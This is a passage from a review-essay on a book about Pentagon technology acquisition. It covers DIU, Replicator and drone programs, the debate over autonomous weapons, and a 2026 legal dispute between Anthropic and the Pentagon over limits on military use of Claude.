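Gerstell complains that the book does not address how to transform defense acquisition as a whole, beyond calling for shorter buying cycles and more of a Silicon Valley mentality. He therefore can't tell whether the subtitle is "descriptive or aspirational". Shah's policy proposals don't address this either. They cover national service, immigration, and a larger role for the National Guard and for the university program that trains officers. Gerstell calls these good ideas but "hardly novel". They might bring more talented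 people into the military and the country, but they wouldn't shift spending from aircraft carriers to drones.

Kirchhoff had sketched something closer to a plan in 2023. He wanted DIU to report to the secretary of defense again, as it had under Carter, and to get $1 billion a year for a three-year trial. He wanted the Pentagon to judge DIU by whether it changed war plans and budgets, and no longer mainly by the contracts it signed. Congress would have to give the Pentagon more freedom to move money and sometimes accept the loss of defense jobs at home.

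DIU soon got the first two. A December 2023 law restored its direct line to the secretary, and its funding rose from $185 million to $983 million in fiscal 2024. Congress added most of the increase without a request from the Pentagon, a sharp change from 2016. Even so, $983 million is about 0.12 percent of an $840 billion defense budget.

DIU promised to set goals by February 2024 for its new mission of delivering technology at scale, but it still had none that September. William Russell, who led the GAO review, told DefenseScoop (2025) that DIU had shown it could "quickly prototype and deliver", but that it needed goals to tell whether it was succeeding at scale.

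### Replicator

Replicator was the first big test of that mission. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years, and DIU helped run the effort. Kirchhoff called it the most important initiative in the department but thought it too small, and its share of weapons spending may be even lower than he and Shah say. The total cost is not public, but the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists $300 million that the Pentagon asked to shift from other programs, $200 million in new money for 2024 and a request for $500 million for 2025. That is about $1 billion over three fiscal years. Shah and Kirchhoff put Replicator at 0.7 percent of a $280 billion weapons budget, which would be about $2 billion in a single year.

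By the deadline, Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands. The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret. T.S. Allen, who had run the effort at DIU, said that thousands more were on contract and still being built when he left. He called the effort "sort of, mission accomplished", according to Aviation Today (2025). Other supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that the real purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys drones.

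Replicator fell short by LaPlante's test of numbers and timing, although getting hundreds of drones to troops in two years is fast by Pentagon standards. The department's leaders supported the program, so their inattention can't be the main explanation. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had warned Congress in October 2023 that the acquisition system could not meet the timetable except in very limited cases, outside the normal rules. There were also doubts about whether the chosen drones could fly far enough to be useful in the Pacific.

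The Pentagon later moved Replicator's drones from DIU to a new group under Special Operations Command. It gave the second part of the program, defense against small drones, to a separate task force, which announced its first purchase in January 2026.

### The rest of the Pentagon catches up

In March 2025 the Pentagon moved toward adopting DIU's methods, as Shah had hoped, when Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to make CSOs and OTAs their default way of buying software. So far the order has had little visible effect on spending. *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use*, from the market research service GovWin, found mixed results in the first months, and a year later GovWin reported that defense spending on OTAs "remains steady". Even with faster contracts, officials still need money for new purchases.

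Doug Beck, a former Apple executive who had directed DIU since 2023, resigned in August 2025. His successor, Owen West, and West's deputy, Travis Metz, are now promoting Drone Dominance, a Pentagon program with a much larger drone order than Replicator's. By June 2026 the Pentagon had ordered 30,000 small drones under the program and planned to order 60,000 more, according to Eurasia Review. Deliveries had begun, but most of the 30,000 had not yet reached the troops.

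Some newer companies have crossed the valley of death. *Shooting to prominence* (2026), an article on the new defense companies, reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Palantir's Maven command system a program of record and the Army gave Anduril a contract worth up to $20 billion over ten years. SpektreWorks, an Arizona startup, unveiled a prototype attack drone, and American forces deployed it against Iran eight months later. Shah and Kirchhoff want that kind of speed, though copying Iran's Shahed drone helped SpektreWorks achieve it.

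The overall budget has changed much less. Newcomers receive 1 to 2 percent of procurement spending. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, hopes to raise that by "percentage points" each year, but even at two points a year, their share would not reach 10 percent until about 2030. Lockheed Martin, RTX and Northrop Grumman together sold about eight times as much in 2025 as Anduril, Palantir and SpaceX combined. Palantir and SpaceX also get much of their revenue from customers other than the Pentagon.

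A larger share for newcomers would not guarantee more competition either. Scott Bledsoe, who invented an uncrewed combat aircraft called the Fury, sold his startup to Anduril in 2023 after deciding it was too small to win a big defense contract. He worries that the Pentagon is only "creating a new breed of legacy primes". If he is right, the Pentagon will get newer technology from a different handful of companies that may be just as hard to replace.

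## What does the book say Silicon Valley owes the military?

Shah and Kirchhoff believe that American technology companies should help the armed forces, partly for historical reasons. Kirchhoff told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that military money helped start many of Silicon Valley's early companies, including the ones that gave the place its name. In a passage that Gerstell quotes, the book says the Valley and the Pentagon then "stopped talking to each other" sometime in the 1990s.

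Kirchhoff told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that under China's policy of military-civil fusion, a company has to notify the army if its technology might have a military use, and an officer may join its board to watch the technology develop. Shah and Kirchhoff want American companies to help their own military by choice. Kirchhoff thinks freedom is an advantage, and his best guess is that the United States leads in generative AI because its markets are freer and its government has not suppressed the industry as Xi Jinping has.

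The history is accurate, but it doesn't show that the companies owe the military in particular. Laleh Khalili recounts the same events in a 2025 essay for the London Review of Books, from the federal armories that pioneered interchangeable parts to the Pentagon's role in Intel's microprocessors and the internet. She quotes the journalist I.F. Stone, who called firms that grew rich on public funding "collective property but under private control". On that view, Silicon Valley owes the public, which might not want weapons in return. The argument from China is stronger, because it depends on what will happen if the companies refuse to work with the military rather than on past funding.

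### Morals or money?

Shah and Kirchhoff write in the book that the companies were reluctant partly because many engineers had "deep moral objections" to making products that might kill people, and demanded that their employers refuse military contracts. The other reason they give is the long wait for a sale. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Shah played down the moral objections, saying "really the issue wasn't philosophical, it was business". He granted that Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance had caused a lot of distrust, but said the Valley was full of patriots, many of them immigrants, who found the government too hard to work with. Most of his own battles were in Washington, and he took 60 overnight flights there.

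Both explanations can be true, because they apply to different people. A founder worries about running out of money before the Pentagon signs, while an engineer at a rich company is freer to worry about what the product will do. DIU's faster contracts can solve the founder's problem but not the engineer's. The large number of applicants to DIU supports Shah's view of startups, but it is weak evidence about the engineers' views, because people who object to military work don't apply.

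In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program begun in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video with AI. Shah, who had attended some of the project's meetings, says the engineers on it were Indian and Chinese immigrants who "loved it", and that the protesters were "a vocal minority" with no connection to the work. He thinks the episode drew some attention and strengthened the Pentagon's belief that it couldn't trust Silicon Valley, but then passed. The book is harsher, calling ethically concerned engineers "hopelessly naïve" on page 117, according to Bilal's 2025 review.

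In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees protested the project in an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They asked him to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. Google had assured them that its software would not fly drones or launch weapons, but they answered that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. They also wrote that Google could not pass the moral responsibility for its technology to others, and that the project would make the company lose its users' trust and its appeal to recruits.

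Shah is right that the signers were a minority, only a few percent of Google's staff. But their prediction about the software was not naïve. Maven grew from a tool for sorting video into the Palantir command system that the military now uses to find targets. The protesters may have been naïve about what Google's departure would achieve, since other companies took over the work, but that criticism applies only to those who hoped to stop the project, not to those who simply didn't want to build it.

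### Kirchhoff's case for autonomous weapons

Kirchhoff has thought about the objections more than the phrase "hopelessly naïve" suggests. While at the Pentagon, he gave part of his salary to Human Rights Watch, one of the groups behind the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He also sat in White House meetings where Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, argued against autonomous weapons. Kirchhoff respected Russell as a technologist but thought he ignored what political scientists had learned about stability between rival powers.

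Kirchhoff told Cowen in July 2024 that "if you decide not to pursue autonomous weapons, you're going to lose". He argued that a country that gave them up could never know whether its rivals had done the same, because inspectors can't verify software. They can check whether a country is giving up nuclear weapons, which take specialized equipment to make, and can do this "a little bit" for chemical and biological weapons. Kirchhoff added that an arms race need not end in war. He said that nuclear weapons have, by scholarly consensus, made war between great powers less common, and that technological parity can sometimes be stabilizing.

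The point about verification is the strongest. A drone that needs its operator's permission to act may need only a software update to act without it, and no inspector could rule that out. Past treaties partly support this. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons program after signing it. Countries have mostly kept to the 1995 ban on blinding lasers without inspections, but they never needed those lasers to win a war.

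The comparison with nuclear weapons is much weaker. Cowen objected that nuclear weapons might make wars rarer but far worse, and Kirchhoff agreed that not everybody should have them. Nuclear deterrence works because each side is afraid to use its weapons, but Russia and Ukraine both have drones and use them every day. Kirchhoff himself listed Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis among the groups that had used drones effectively against modern militaries, so parity in drones would include many more players than the nuclear powers.

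Later in the same interview, Kirchhoff said that AI is "not at all like nuclear". A country either has a nuclear bomb or doesn't, but he expects differences in AI to resemble the difference between an iPhone 15 and an iPhone 12. He finds this reassuring because gradual change gives countries time to adjust and no sudden reason to start a war. This is a better argument for stability than the nuclear one, but it undercuts his warning about losing. If being somewhat behind in AI is like having an older iPhone, a country can probably take some extra months to test a weapon.

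There are options between giving up autonomous weapons and building them freely. The Pentagon's 2023 policy, for example, allowed them but required appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Kirchhoff said that if Russell's side had managed to pause military development of AI, "we would be even more imperiled in Ukraine today". But Russell's side was campaigning against weapons that attack without human control, and most drones in Ukraine in 2024 had human pilots. Kirchhoff makes a good argument against a ban that only one side obeys, but it doesn't settle how much human control an engineer should build into a weapon.

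### Private labs and public power

Kirchhoff also opposes nationalizing the companies that build the most advanced AI. Some former OpenAI employees suggested in 2024 that the government's national laboratories should play a role. He told Cowen that these laboratories do some things very well but are also "a place where good science goes to die", and advised doubters to drive from Lawrence Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons, to Google's campus.

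He would rather have the FBI and the intelligence agencies help the companies protect themselves from foreign spies. His model is the Enduring Security Framework, which gave technology executives security clearances so that intelligence officials could warn them about planned cyberattacks. He says one such exchange protected American computers from an attack an adversary had prepared. He also wants to keep AI available for civilian uses as far as possible, because a model good at solving military problems might also help cure cancer.

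During his short residency at Anthropic, Kirchhoff worked on AI safety and national security. He came away "incredibly enchanted" by generative AI and eager to learn how to "steer, democratize, and make safe" the technology, so he doesn't treat safe control as a solved problem. But his preference for private labs makes it more urgent to settle who decides what the military may do with technology that it depends on but companies own.

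Bilal complains that the book neglects this question because Shah and Kirchhoff "obsess over" getting technology to the Pentagon. He also finds it ironic that they condemn military-civil fusion and then, on page 170, urge the United States to use its "unique advantages" in much the same way. Shah and Kirchhoff could fairly reply that China compels its companies, while they want American companies to volunteer. That difference is important, but only as long as American companies can safely refuse.

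Hartung is more worried about the idea of a race. Replying to Shah and Kirchhoff's *New York Times* essay, he objects to their description of a "civilizational race" with China because once a race becomes the main reason to build something, any attempt to limit it looks like losing. He notes that they never mention negotiating limits with China, which he thinks would benefit both countries. He fears that armies trying to strike faster will eventually remove people from the decision, and that a malfunction could then cause mass slaughter. The best available reply is Kirchhoff's point about verification, which suggests that negotiations would be hard but doesn't justify skipping them.

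Hartung also points out that venture capital firms have put tens of billions of dollars into defense startups, and that companies working on military AI have hired dozens of former military and Pentagon officials to make their case in Washington. Shah has a financial stake of his own through Shield Capital. The book is open about his and Kirchhoff's work as investors, and Shah may sincerely believe in what he funds. Hartung agrees with them that the Pentagon's way of buying weapons is badly out of date. The conflict of interest matters less on that point than on questions the book passes over, such as how much testing a weapon needs, because caution costs investors money.

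Khalili's main concern is ownership. She says that technology companies have turned their products into services, so the Pentagon subscribes to software that the companies still control and can switch off. Her example is Elon Musk, who she says briefly cut Ukraine's access to Starlink. She also quotes Shah and Kirchhoff approving of lawsuits in which Palantir and SpaceX challenged how the military awarded contracts. They wrote that the suits were "forcing the Pentagon to rethink its acquisition process", partly by shaming it.

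Kirchhoff in effect answers that companies such as Anduril build weapons faster than the prime contractors and at far less expense to the taxpayer. He may be right about the price, but this answer doesn't address the off switch.

### What happened when a company set limits

By 2025 the big AI companies had mostly accepted military work, as Shah had said they would. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google withdrew its post-Maven promise not to build AI for weapons. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude was the first of the most advanced AI models on classified government networks. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026).

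The companies and the Pentagon then disagreed over the terms. In a memo quoted by the American Enterprise Institute, the Pentagon told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 only Musk's company xAI had agreed to such terms, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still had restrictions. Anthropic kept two of its limits, refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human intervention.

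Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current AI was too unreliable for robotic weapons and would endanger troops and civilians, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He also said that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do. According to Semafor, the Pentagon's position was that the military should decide how to use AI, as it does with any other weapon it buys. Thayer (2026) added in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company is free to decline the government's business, but commanders face too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

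This argument has some merit. Voters can't remove Amodei, and a commander can't stop during an operation to check a supplier's terms. Khalili also objects to companies that keep control of what the public pays for, though she is unlikely to want the Pentagon to have fewer limits. But the argument justifies finding another supplier, and the Pentagon went much further. Hegseth threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, label the company a "supply chain risk", or force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

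Duffy recounts that Hegseth announced the label on February 27, hours before American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools. No American company had received the label before. The government told all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, "even if unrelated to the military", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

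Soon afterward OpenAI announced its own agreement, which it said had all the safety terms Anthropic wanted and more. If so, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for limits it accepted from OpenAI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the talks, told Fortune that he wanted "all of them" on "the same exact terms" so he would not depend on any one company. By the end of August, Pentagon staff could use ChatGPT, Grok and Google's Gemini on the department's AI portal, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

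The dispute complicates the book's idea of a duty that companies take on by choice. Anthropic had volunteered earlier than its competitors, and it objected to two uses, not to military work in general. When the government threatened to compel it, the United States moved closer to the system that Shah and Kirchhoff criticize in China, though it remained far from it, since Anthropic could sue and at first won.

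The moral objections had not passed either. Employees of rival AI companies signed open letters supporting Anthropic, Fortune reported, and a leading robotics engineer at OpenAI resigned. Surveillance, the subject of Snowden's leaks, was again one of the main issues. Shah had spent two years persuading startups that the Pentagon could be a good customer, but its punishment of Anthropic gave companies a new business reason to stay away. In *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026), a March letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation, retired admirals, former officials and others warned that government contracts now carried "the risk of existential retaliation".

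Neither Shah nor Kirchhoff signed the letter, and public comments from either on the dispute are hard to find. Kirchhoff's remarks in 2024 could support both sides. He warned the government to be "very careful" about exerting control over breakthrough technology, but he also said that a country without autonomous weapons would lose.

The courts have also disagreed. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in August 2026 and called the government's evidence "slim". In September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided a parallel case for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental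 black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). They meant this as a reason to let the Pentagon distrust its supplier, but Amodei gives a similar reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials, including two former national security advisers, support the request and say that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors". The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026) wrote that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely.

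The signers of the March letter wanted Congress to set the limits instead of leaving them to a contract dispute. That would address both the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives and Anthropic's complaint about outdated law. So far Congress has done little. A bipartisan Senate bill from October would require new reports, but its guidance for large AI contractors would be voluntary, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

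McKay (2026) reports in *The Future of War Is These Four Jerks, Apparently* that on September 30 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Hegseth also chose Musk, Anduril's founder Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich to write a report on the future of warfare within 120 days. Musk and Luckey both run companies that sell to the Pentagon.
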